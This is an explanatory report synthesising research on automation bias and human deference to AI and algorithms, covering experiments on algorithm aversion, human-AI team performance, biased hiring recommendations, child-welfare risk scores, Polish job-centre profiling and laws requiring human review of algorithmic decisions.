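The experiment can't measure overreliance because the researchers did not score any diagnosis as correct. It does show how an AI could make a mistaken patient more confident by agreeing with them. The pathology experiment found a similar effect among experts whose errors matched the AI's.

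Röthlingshöfer and colleagues had expected a human-like voice to strengthen the effect. Participants heard half the recommendations in a voice with breaths and hesitations and half in a flat, mechanical one. They rated the human-like voice as warmer and more trustworthy, but the type of voice made no detectable difference to their decisions. Like the survey of knowledge workers, this suggests that general trust is a poor predictor of whether someone will follow particular advice.

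### Time pressure and shared responsibility

If people defer to save effort, they should defer more when they are short of time. Some of Lee and colleagues' respondents said they did. One sales representative had little time to think about what the AI produced because missing a daily quota could mean losing the job. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people given 25 seconds to decide disagreed with wrong AI predictions more often than people given ten.

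Time pressure does not always increase overreliance on AI. Shaw and Nave's participants did not follow wrong advice more often under a 30-second limit, and pathology experts did not make more harmful switches under a ten-second limit. In the nine-country experiment, people switched more often in the harder rounds, which gave them less time and hid more of the aircraft. Switching rose by 3.5 percentage points after AI advice and 4.1 points after human advice, so people seem to have relied more on advice in general, not on AI in particular.

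The results may differ because a short time limit makes it harder both to take advice and to check it. A limit of a few seconds is also very different from a heavy workload. None of these experiments reproduced the situation of a person with a quota, who has to decide day after day which outputs are worth checking.

People may also check less because they expect someone else to do it. One marketer in Lee and colleagues' survey left verification to another part of the team. This is reasonable if those colleagues do check, but they may assume the marketer already has.

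*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) gives little support to the related idea that people follow AI so that it will share the blame if things go wrong. Observers rated how responsibility was divided between an adviser and a person who had followed the advice, with higher scores putting more of it on the adviser. For selfish advice, the average was 35.7 when the adviser was an AI and 37.8 when it was a human, so someone who wanted to shift blame would do slightly better with a human adviser. But the ratings only show what observers think, and people may still defer to AI in the mistaken hope that it will protect them from blame.

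### Expertise

Findings on expertise conflict partly because the word can mean either skill at the task or knowledge of AI. Skill at the task usually makes people rely less on advice. In the nine-country experiment, people who got every practice round right changed their answers 18% of the time after AI advice, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite a study of clinical software in which non-specialists were especially likely to accept wrong recommendations.

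The studies of radiologists and physicians show that skilled people can also rely too much on AI. Lee and colleagues measured self-confidence, which they warn may not match real ability. An overconfident beginner might think hard about an AI's answer and then wrongly overrule it.

The evidence that knowledge of AI affects deference is weaker. Horowitz and Kahn found a modest curved relationship between the two, but the comparison with West Point showed no effect of background in AI. In Pakistan, physicians with 20 hours of AI training still did worse when some of ChatGPT's recommendations contained errors. Learning how AI works may matter less than seeing how often a particular system is right.

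Experience with AI that is usually right can encourage deference. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation-bias errors with systems that were always highly accurate than with systems whose accuracy varied. Some workers in Lee and colleagues' survey said they had stopped questioning AI on simple tasks because it had usually been right.

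## When is it reasonable to defer to an AI?

It is reasonable for a person to defer to an AI that is better than they are at a task, provided that its mistakes would cause less trouble than the checking needed to catch them. By that standard, people often defer too little. But the standard is hard to apply because users seldom know how reliable the AI is on a particular question.

### The case for following the better judge

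If a system is right 95% of the time and its user 80%, a user who always follows it makes five mistakes in 100 decisions instead of 20. Reviewing every decision means reading 95 correct answers to find five wrong ones, and it lowers accuracy if the user introduces more errors than they correct.

This argument is much older than chatbots. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies that compared experts' forecasts of outcomes such as exam results and parole violations with those of simple statistical formulas, and the formulas did better. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) cites a later analysis of 136 studies in which algorithms beat human forecasters by 10% on average.

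People may also override a good system to look skilled. In the economic model in *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024), following the algorithm makes workers look as if they have little skill, so they sometimes overrule it even when their own information is worse. The paper cites a study in which 90% of judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode its recommendations.

Shaw and Nave partly agree, writing that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational" and that deferring to a statistically superior system may even be the best policy.

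### Aversion and appreciation

Dietvorst and colleagues ran five experiments, with 2,367 participants in total, to find out why people reject algorithms that outperform them. In three, people used application files to forecast how well MBA students had done. In the other two, they forecast how US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same information. Four of the experiments varied whether people saw the model's results, a human's results, both or neither in practice rounds. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or a human's. In most of the experiments, the human forecasts were the participant's own.

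The human forecasters' errors were 15–29% larger than the model's in forecasts about students and 90–97% larger in forecasts about airline passengers. Yet in all four experiments, people who had seen the model forecast were less likely to bet on it than people who hadn't. Of the 741 people who saw both sets of results, 83% saw the model do better. Even the people in this group chose the model less often than those who had never seen it perform, though in one experiment this difference could have been due to chance.

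Seeing the model's mistakes lowered people's confidence in it, while seeing their own larger mistakes did not reliably lower their confidence in themselves. But the model was not very accurate. In the first experiment, people earned a dollar for each of ten forecasts that came within five percentiles of the truth. The model's forecasts would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own. The model therefore missed the target more than four times out of five, and someone who watched it do so might understandably but wrongly think they could hardly do worse.

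Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite preference among people who had not seen their adviser make mistakes. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice and guessed again. The advice was always 163 pounds, one pound below his true weight, but the researchers told some people that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from earlier participants. They measured its influence as

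weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess).

Someone who first guessed 143 pounds and then moved to 153, halfway to the advice, would score 0.5. The average score was 0.45 when participants were told the advice came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they were told the same advice came from people. Predictions of song rankings and romantic attraction gave similar results. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the result for attraction, and the researchers expected people to favour the human advice.

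Logg and colleagues also reused the airline task, without any practice rounds. They found that 88% of people staked their bonus on the algorithm over another participant's forecast, and 66% did so over their own. This is compatible with the earlier experiments, in which people who had seen no results either favoured the model or had no clear preference. People seem to start out willing to trust an algorithm, then judge its errors more harshly than their own.

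Even people who appreciate algorithms may underuse them. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues told participants that an algorithm's advice drew on 314 people's estimates. Participants would have been most accurate if they had adopted the advice outright, but on average they moved only 34% of the way towards it. Seventy US national security professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, and when the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than those of ordinary online participants. That comparison rests on only three forecasts, one of which came with poor advice.

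In *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), Jackson Lu and seven co-authors tried to reconcile the conflicting findings. According to MIT Sloan, they combined the results of more than 160 studies, covering over 80,000 participants. Coders rated each study on how capable people would think the AI was compared with a human, and on how much the task seemed to need a personal approach. Lu explains in MIT's *How we really judge AI* that people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than a human and that personal treatment is unnecessary. Forecasting sales can meet both conditions. The experiments on aversion fit this account if people think an algorithm is less capable after seeing it err.

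Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 results from 76,142 people and found a slight aversion to AI on average, of about a fifth of a standard deviation. They argue that this aversion depends strongly on context, is changing quickly and often comes from how researchers study it. Neither meta-analysis shows whether people's preferences were wise, since preferring a human is a mistake only where the AI would have done at least as well.

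### Do people and AI do better together?

If people could tell good advice from bad, a person working with an AI should do better than either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, tested this prediction using 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with almost entirely different studies. Both analyses express differences in performance as Hedges' g, roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages.

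| | 2024 analysis | October 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| Person with AI, compared with person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Person with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

AI usually helps people, but on average the stronger of the two would have done better alone than the combination did. In the 2024 analysis, the combination beat both when people were better than the AI (+0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (−0.54).

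Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. When it was to classify pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73%, and people with the AI 90%. The AI was worse than its users at classifying birds but still helped them, presumably because they could tell when it was wrong. People who could barely spot a fake review had little basis for deciding when to overrule the AI.

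People may also habitually compromise between their own judgment and an algorithm's. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) describes research by Balakrishnan and colleagues in which people blended the two, relying on the algorithm too much when their own knowledge was more valuable and too little when it was less valuable.

These averages should be read with some caution. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the 2024 analysis showed no overall gain or loss when limited to studies from 2022–23. In the 2026 update, only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone, so the −0.35 figure comes from a small and perhaps unusual group of experiments. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work. "The better of the two" is also a demanding standard, because a hospital or an employer has to test both to know which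 to choose.

The type of work also matters. In the 2024 analysis, the losses from combining people and AI came from decision tasks, where people chose from fixed options. In tasks such as writing or making images, the combination did slightly better than either alone (+0.19), though this could have been chance. The 2026 update found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task. Handing over a whole subtask may therefore work better than having a person second-guess every answer, but Vaccaro and colleagues warn that they have not shown the division of labour caused the improvement.

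Conversation with an AI may help too. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with one of two language models. Alone, people got 55.5% right, GPT-4o 71% and Llama-3.1-8B 39%. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and Llama by 16. People improved even on questions that the AI could not solve by itself.

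They then applied the same kind of analysis to an earlier experiment in which 1,621 people saw an AI's advice and explanations but could not talk to it. On every question the AI got wrong, those people did worse than people working alone. The tasks and systems also differed, so conversation may not explain the whole difference. But a user who can ask follow-up questions may get something useful from a model whose first answer would have been wrong.

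### How accurate does a chatbot have to be?

Shaw and Nave's first experiment makes it possible to estimate how accurate their chatbot would have had to be for access to it to help. People solved 45.8% of the puzzles without it, 71.0% when it had the right answer and 31.5% when it had the wrong one. If it is right a share p of the time, people with access should on average solve this percentage:

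71.0p + 31.5(1 − p).

The result passes 45.8 when p is about 0.36. Right answers helped people more than wrong ones hurt them, so the chatbot could be wrong more often than right and still do no harm on average.

| Chatbot is right | People with optional access solve | Copying every answer would solve |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 41.4% | 25% |
| 36% | 45.7% | 36% |
| 50% | 51.3% | 50% |
| 75% | 61.1% | 75% |
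| 95% | 69.0% | 95% |

Once the chatbot is right more than about 52% of the time, people would do better by copying all its answers than they actually did. When it is right 95% of the time, they would do 26 points better.

Most of those 26 points come from puzzles on which people never asked the chatbot. They opened the chat on only about 54% of puzzles. Their success rate on the puzzles where they didn't ask can be estimated from how often they followed right answers when they did. It was about 45%, roughly the same as for people who had no chatbot. With a chatbot that was right 95% of the time, not asking would account for about 23 of the 26 points, and rejecting right answers would account for the rest. Accepting every answer without checking would lower the average score much less than not using the chatbot.

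This calculation assumes that people would behave the same way whatever the value of p. They probably would not, since people with a highly accurate chatbot might consult it more often but catch fewer of its errors. The calculation also assumes that a model's own mistakes would mislead people as often as the planted ones did.

### What average accuracy leaves out

Every puzzle in that calculation counts the same, but a wrong film recommendation and a wrong drug dose do not. Let L be the cost of an error, c the cost of a check and d the chance that the check would catch the error. Checking is then worthwhile when

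(1 − p) × d × L > c.

Suppose an AI is wrong once in 100 answers, and a two-minute check would catch 80% of its errors. Users would then spend an average of 250 minutes checking for each error they caught, so checking is worthwhile only if an error would be worse than losing that much time. (This ignores any right answers that users reject after checking.) Users therefore don't need to check everything. They can skip the check for a dinner recipe, but should check a contract or a prescription, where an error could do serious harm.

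Average accuracy can also hide a change in the kind of mistake people make. In a study by Marcoccia and colleagues, people given an AI nearly stopped saying "I don't know". A score that treats "I don't know" and a wrong answer alike would miss much of the harm of a wrong answer if the person would otherwise have asked a specialist.

The rule also requires the user to know p for their own question, and a published average may be a poor guide to it. If one question in ten is unusual, an AI that is always right on routine questions and right half the time on unusual ones will be right 95% of the time overall. For a person with an unusual question, p is 0.5, and they may not realise it is unusual.

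Real AI systems are uneven in ways that are hard to predict. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes AI performance as "jagged". As of February 2026, leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions but still struggled with tasks such as counting the objects in an image. Newer models may no longer have those weaknesses, but users still cannot assume that a system that solves hard problems will also be right about easier ones, as they often could with a human expert.

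Deferring to an AI can be sensible for each person and still make a group less accurate. Suppose three doctors are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently. If they vote, the majority is right 97.2% of the time. If all three instead copy one AI that is right 95% of the time, each doctor becomes more accurate, but the majority is right only 95% of the time. They all make the same mistakes, so a second opinion from a colleague who copied the same AI adds nothing. Real doctors' errors overlap too, so the loss would be smaller in practice, but at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week when Bengio and colleagues wrote. Shared errors can also persist if they enter the records on which later decisions depend.

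Rare errors may also be harder to notice. Bengio and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably. A long run of correct answers could plausibly encourage such a view.

A more accurate system can still be the better choice even if people check it less carefully. Four errors get through if people accept 80% of the errors of a system that is wrong five times in 100, compared with one if they accept every error of a system that is wrong once in 100. But an organisation that relies on a human reviewer to catch that one error would have no protection against it.

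## Does a human reviewer correct an algorithm's errors and bias, or pass them on?

Reviewers do both. They are most likely to correct an algorithm when they can see something it missed and have the time and authority to act on it. Otherwise they tend to pass on its biases, and some add their own. Many laws still count having a reviewer as a safeguard.

### Choosing between equally qualified applicants

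Human review is normal in hiring. Only 21% of companies reject applicants without it, according to a 2024 survey by the company Resume Builder. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, which cites that survey, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether people would counteract an AI with a racial preference. They recruited 575 people in the United States through an online platform, and 528 of them provided usable data. Each person did four rounds of screening, with four minutes per round to read five CVs and choose three applicants to interview.

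All the applicants were fictitious men. Four were about equally well qualified, and a separate group of raters had checked this. Two of the four were White, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The CVs signalled race through names and membership of groups such as an Asian student union. The fifth applicant had experience in a different occupation. Anyone who rejected him therefore had to choose two applicants from one racial group and one from the other, and the researchers recorded which group had the majority.

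People saw no recommendations in the first round. In the other three rounds, which came in random order, a simulated AI recommended applicants. In one round it was neutral and recommended one White applicant and one from the other group. In another it was moderately biased, at a level the researchers set by having three real language models rank CVs. In the remaining round it was severely biased and recommended only applicants from one group. The researchers also varied which group the AI favoured. Half the 16 occupations were high-status jobs that pay over $110,000 a year, such as construction manager, and half were low-status jobs that pay about $30,000 to $35,000, such as housekeeper.

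The table shows how often the AI favoured White applicants and how often people chose a White majority, as estimated by the researchers' statistical model:

| AI recommendations | High-status jobs: AI | High-status jobs: people | Low-status jobs: AI | Low-status jobs: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Neutral | 50.0% | 48.8% | 50.0% | 53.7% |
| Moderate bias for White applicants | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
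| Moderate bias against them | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
| Severe bias for White applicants | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
| Severe bias against them | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

Without AI, people showed no reliable racial preference. When they used a moderately biased AI, their choices were about as biased as its recommendations. When the AI was severely biased, their choices matched its bias 85% to 91% of the time.

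The 90% figure is the most widely repeated. The headline of a trade article, *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* (Norton, 2026), applies it to recruiters, but the participants were members of the public. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) attributes it to "moderately biased AI", but it comes from an AI that favoured one group every time. The 75% figure, for moderate bias, is a better guide to current risks because that level of bias came from real models. The University of Washington's title, *People mirror AI systems hiring biases, study finds* (2025), is closer to the results, since people roughly reproduced whatever degree of bias they saw.

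With three interview places for four qualified applicants, an even-handed person gives each applicant a 75% chance. At the table's rates for high-status jobs, a severe bias for White applicants raises each White applicant's chance to about 95% and lowers each equally qualified rival's to about 55%. A moderate bias makes the chances 87.5% and 62.5%. These gaps are a large disadvantage for somebody who applies for many jobs, but the 90% does not mean that nine in ten of the people chosen were White.

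Participants had little reason to overrule the AI in any one round. The applicants were about equally good, so a recommendation could serve as a tie-breaker, and there is nothing wrong with a single shortlist of two White applicants and one Black applicant. The discrimination appears only across many shortlists, and each participant saw just one from the severely biased AI. A recruiter who handles hundreds might notice the pattern, or might miss it unless someone counted. The AI also never recommended the unqualified applicant, so the experiment can't show whether people would have followed its advice to choose someone plainly worse.

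The AI influenced even people who rated its recommendations as poor. When it was severely biased against White applicants for high-status jobs, these people were about 45 percentage points less likely to choose a majority of White applicants than with no AI. Hiring experience and familiarity with AI in hiring made no noticeable difference to people's choices. These comparisons were exploratory, and some of the groups may have been small.

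Wilson and colleagues also had some participants first take an implicit association test, which times how quickly people pair racial groups with words about status. Employers use similar tests in bias training. They report that taking the test first could increase the selection of applicants who did not fit racial stereotypes by 13%. But none of the individual comparisons behind that figure was statistically significant, so it is a weak basis for a training programme.

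Real recruiters may start out less even-handed than these participants. In a 2004 field experiment, CVs with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than CVs with Black-sounding names. People who know that researchers are watching may take more care, especially when the CVs mention race openly. If an employer's recruiters are biased, a neutral AI might lead to fairer results than no AI. Because these participants always did the round without AI first, their experiment can't show whether people keep an AI's preferences after they stop using it.

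### Advice that fits a stereotype

Wilson's participants followed the AI about as readily when it favoured White applicants as when it favoured others. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, who study public administration, found no evidence of automation bias in experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023. Participants judged a teacher after seeing a prediction of the teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert, and they followed the algorithm no more than the expert.

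A second experiment gave the same result and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. People were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, again with no clear difference between predictions from an algorithm and those from a person. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc use the term "selective adherence" for following algorithmic advice more readily when it matches existing beliefs or stereotypes.

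Alon-Barkat and Busuioc then repeated the experiment with civil servants, who showed neither automation bias nor selective adherence. The Netherlands had just had a scandal in which the tax authority, using a risk-scoring algorithm among other methods, wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but there was no test from before the scandal to show whether the officials had changed or had always differed from the public.

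The hiring and teacher experiments tested different things, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Wilson and colleagues compared AI advice with no advice in hiring, while the Dutch teacher experiments compared an algorithm's advice with a person's. If people follow advice from an algorithm and a person equally readily, the first comparison will show a large effect and the second will show none. Wilson's participants might have deferred just as much to a colleague's shortlist.

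The studies also differed in the evidence people had besides the prediction. In the Dutch experiments, that evidence pointed against the prediction, so people needed a reason to follow it anyway, and a stereotype could give them one. People choosing between equally good applicants needed no such reason. Stereotypes may matter most when the evidence conflicts, though neither team tested this.

Selective adherence can produce unfair results even when the algorithm is unbiased. Suppose a fraud-detection system wrongly flags 10% of honest claimants in each of two groups. If reviewers clear half the wrong flags in one group but only a fifth in the other, 5% of honest claimants in the first group and 8% in the second remain under suspicion. The reviewers have reduced errors in both groups but created a disparity that an audit of the software alone would not detect.

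### Child-welfare calls with mistaken scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provided unusually good evidence of what trained staff do when an algorithm is wrong. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county began showing them a risk score from 1 to 20 for most calls, based on the estimated chance that a child would later be removed from home or be the subject of another call. If the score for removal was 18 or more, the system labelled the investigation mandatory, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to decline it.

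For a time, the system calculated some scores from wrong inputs, often because the database returned a zero where the family had a record. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones the workers had seen.

The workers did take the tool into account. They still investigated about 45% of calls, but they chose different ones. Among calls with a correct score in the mandatory-investigation range, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

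Workers investigated 66% of all calls that carried the mandatory label and overrode the label on the other 34%. They overrode 43% of the mistaken labels, so they must have overridden fewer than 34% of the correct ones. They could therefore tell the two apart to some extent, but they still investigated 57% of the calls labeled by mistake. Some of those investigations may have been justified, because a call can warrant one for reasons that the score leaves out, such as what the caller says.

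The workers were much better at noticing scores that were too low. Among calls that showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those where the correct score was higher, compared with around 30% of the others. Their suspicions were usually well founded. After investigating, social workers offered services to more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the other families in that range.

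Workers were about as likely to investigate a call that should have had the mandatory label whatever score they saw, even if the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. Skitka's students, by contrast, often missed events that their monitoring aid did not flag. Hotline workers had to consider every call, so a low score could not leave a family unnoticed the way a silent alarm can leave a fault unnoticed.

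Workers did less well at correcting the scores of calls that were rated too high. They clearly investigated fewer of these calls only in the highest score range. Perhaps they preferred to risk a needless visit than to miss a child in danger, though a needless visit also burdens the family.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think access to other information was important. The workers heard the call and could look up the county's records, which still held the correct history. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Wilson's participants had only the CVs, which gave them no reason to prefer one qualified applicant to another.

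The Allegheny result is therefore encouraging but fairly specific to its circumstances. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that staff who join after such a tool arrives may never learn to work without it. The fault also left the underlying records intact. If those records had been wrong, or had reflected years of closer surveillance of poor families, a worker who consulted them would have found support for the tool's mistake.

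The county's workers did not widen racial gaps with their overrides. After the tool arrived, they investigated slightly fewer calls about Black children and slightly more about White children. Among calls whose correct score made an investigation mandatory, the investigation rate rose for both groups.

Judges have often used the same freedom less well. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites studies of courts that use algorithms to estimate whether a defendant is likely to reoffend or miss a hearing. In several US jurisdictions, judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants and detained them instead. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than White defendants with the same score. One study that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite found that a racial gap grew because judges overrode low and moderate scores more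 often for Black defendants, and because judges in whiter counties followed the tool more closely.

A judge may know something about a defendant that the score omits, so not every departure from the score is a mistake. But the evidence from the courts shows that frequent overrides don't prove good oversight, even though an organisation could take them as evidence that its staff think for themselves.

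### Override rates in Polish job centres

From 2014, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups. It added up points for 24 pieces of information, including age, gender, disability and interview answers. Between 2% and 5% of people went into the first group, which was for those expected to find work easily. About two thirds went into the second, which received most of the help. The remaining third or so had the most serious difficulties, and in practice job centres offered them little.

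Clerks at Polish job centres were supposed to treat an algorithm's profiling as advice and make the decision themselves, but early statistics showed them overriding just under one result in 100, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. Other evidence suggests that many of the clerks did not trust the system at all, so the low override rate may not be a sign of automation bias. In a government evaluation, 44% of local job centres said that the profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% said that it should change.

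AlgorithmWatch reports that clerks mostly lacked the time to consider results in detail, and that some feared trouble from their supervisors if anyone later questioned an override. In *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) studied the same clerks using interviews, documents and statistics. They found that the clerks were reluctant to overrule the algorithm even though they were critical of it, and that this reluctance depended on government policy and on how each office was run.

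They also found that clerks worked around the algorithm without openly correcting it. Part of the score came from an interview in which the clerk had to match a person's account of their main obstacle to work with one of 22 preset answers. A clerk who wanted a different result could, at least in principle, choose an answer that produced it and then accept that result. The log would record agreement, although the clerk had in effect overruled the algorithm.

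HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018) describes some clerks who let the computer decide, others who treated its result as one part of a wider assessment, and others who adjusted the profile to suit what the unemployed person expected. Any of these practices could produce an override rate of 1%.

A low override rate can therefore mean that staff trust the system too much, that it is usually right, that overriding it is too risky or time-consuming, or that staff disagree in ways the log doesn't record. Only the first is automation bias. In Poland, clerks' fear of supervisors and lack of time would probably have kept overrides low even if every clerk had thought the algorithm worthless. Training clerks to be more sceptical would have done little to reduce either.

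The rate does set a limit on how many errors the official procedure can have corrected. If staff override a share r of results and a share e of results are wrong, then even if every override is right, they correct at most

r / e

of the errors, as long as r is smaller than e. With an override rate of 1%, clerks could have corrected every error if the algorithm was wrong about one person in 100, but no more than a tenth of the errors if it was wrong about one in ten. The limit says nothing about informal workarounds, and it needs an error rate that Poland did not publish. It isn't even clear what a correct profile was, since the groups partly reflected a political choice about whom to help.

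Poland's national audit office concluded that the system was ineffective and could lead to discrimination, because single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to end up in the third group. The people affected had no right to learn how the algorithm worked or to challenge its result. This left clerks as the main safeguard, though they had little time and some reason to be afraid.

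Clerks' overrides did not end the profiling. Campaigners obtained the scoring rules through freedom of information requests and litigation, and the country's human rights commissioner took the matter to the Constitutional Court. In 2018 the court ruled that the government had breached the constitution by deciding what data to use, because parliament should have made that decision. The government then moved to abolish the system by December 2019.

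### Laws that depend on a reviewer

Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals on human oversight of algorithms in government. Twenty of these restrict decisions that a machine makes alone. The best known is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". Another 14 stress that officials must keep their discretion, and the remaining seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

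The first kind of rule, read literally, stops applying once a person has even a nominal part in the decision, so an agency can easily evade it by adding someone to approve the machine's results. European and British regulators have warned that approval without real review does not count. Some guidance also says that if reviewers agree with an algorithm too often, the decision should count as automated. But this gives agencies a reason to want more overrides whether or not they are right, and a reviewer could satisfy it by rejecting results at random.

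The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, goes further and names automation bias. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. High-risk uses include hiring, access to public benefits and many kinds of policing.

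Awareness of automation bias may help less than lawmakers hope, since training that explained it only partly reduced errors among Skitka's students. For systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features, Article 14 of the Act also requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for the police and border authorities. Checking separately gives the second person a better chance of noticing what the first missed. Adding a second crew member did not reduce errors in Skitka's experiment, but her pairs worked together.

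These duties do not yet apply, so nobody can say how well Article 14 works in practice. In July 2026 an amendment postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and public benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety law.

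Green objects to the whole approach. He argues first that people cannot do what these policies ask. They struggle to judge the quality of an algorithm's predictions, and explanations and training have not reliably solved the problem. The task is also odd, because agencies adopt algorithms expecting them to predict better than their staff, then ask the same staff to find the algorithms' mistakes.

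Green's second argument is that ineffective oversight can be worse than none, because it makes a bad system look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates whether defendants will be arrested again. The court worried about the tool's accuracy and fairness but allowed judges to consider its scores when sentencing, provided the scores did not determine the sentence. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and then it has to be good enough to do so. The court relied on the judge's discretion and so avoided deciding whether COMPAS was good enough to change sentences.

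Oversight rules also shift blame onto frontline staff. After police in Detroit arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the technology blamed the officers. The police chief did the same, saying that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed". Yet he had also admitted that the system was wrong about 96% of the time. The officers investigated badly, but the department's leaders chose to give them such an unreliable tool.

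The same question of blame arose after a strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children during the 2026 US-Israeli war on Iran. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI. Palantir, whose Maven system helped the military select targets, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reports in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November 2026, so it remains unclear whether overreliance played any part.

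Green's case against reviewers is strong for the courts but weaker for the hotline. He mentions the Allegheny study as an exception to most of the evidence. Much of the other evidence comes from experiments in which members of the public predicted outcomes from a few facts about a stranger. They had no records to consult and no experience of the work, both of which seem to have helped the hotline staff. De-Arteaga and colleagues also give a reason to keep reviewers even if they are no better than the algorithm on average. Software faults are always possible, and a fully automated hotline would have followed every mistaken score.

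The affected person can also speak to a reviewer, and may tell them something important that an algorithm scoring a fixed list of facts cannot take into account. But this helps only if the reviewer has time to listen, and the Polish clerks mostly did not have time.

Green wants agencies to justify in writing why an algorithm suits a decision, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and to obtain public approval before they use it. He does not propose to let algorithms decide alone. If people would not trust an algorithm without a reviewer, and nobody can show that the reviewer helps, he thinks the agency should not adopt it.

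This would sensibly put the burden of proof on agencies, though they would find it hard to meet. Allegheny County had strong evidence about its reviewers only because the software had failed while they were using it and the county let researchers study the failure. An agency that has not yet introduced a system would have to rely on a trial, in which staff may be more careful than they will be after a year of routine approvals. It would probably have to repeat the test once the system was in use.

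## How do accepted recommendations become feedback loops?

When people accept an AI's mistakes, those mistakes can return in later decisions and create a feedback loop in three ways. The mistakes can enter the data used to train the next version of the system, and mathematical models and simulations show how this loop could work. People can also pick up the AI's bias and repeat it on their own, and experiments show them absorbing it in a single session. Or they can lose the skill they need to notice the AI's errors. One study in working hospitals found a decline in skill, but later studies have not confirmed it.

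### Mistakes that become training data

Suppose an employer's hiring system favours one group by 10 percentage points. Recruiters follow its recommendations in some cases and decide without any bias in the rest, and the employer trains the next version on their decisions. Let e be the system's error, d the share of cases in which recruiters defer, and a the factor by which retraining exaggerates patterns in the data. The next version's error is then

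a × d × e.

If a is 1.2 and recruiters defer in 90% of cases, each round of retraining multiplies the error by 1.08, so a 10-point error grows to about 14.7 points after five rounds. If they defer in 70% of cases, each round multiplies it by 0.84, and it shrinks to about 4.2 points over the same five rounds. The error grows whenever a × d is more than 1, which here means deference above about 83%. That much deference is plausible, since participants in the hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues reproduced a moderate bias almost in full.

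This model is only an illustration, and it is generous to the recruiters. If they have a bias of their own, h, in the same direction, the next error is

a × [d × e + (1 − d) × h].

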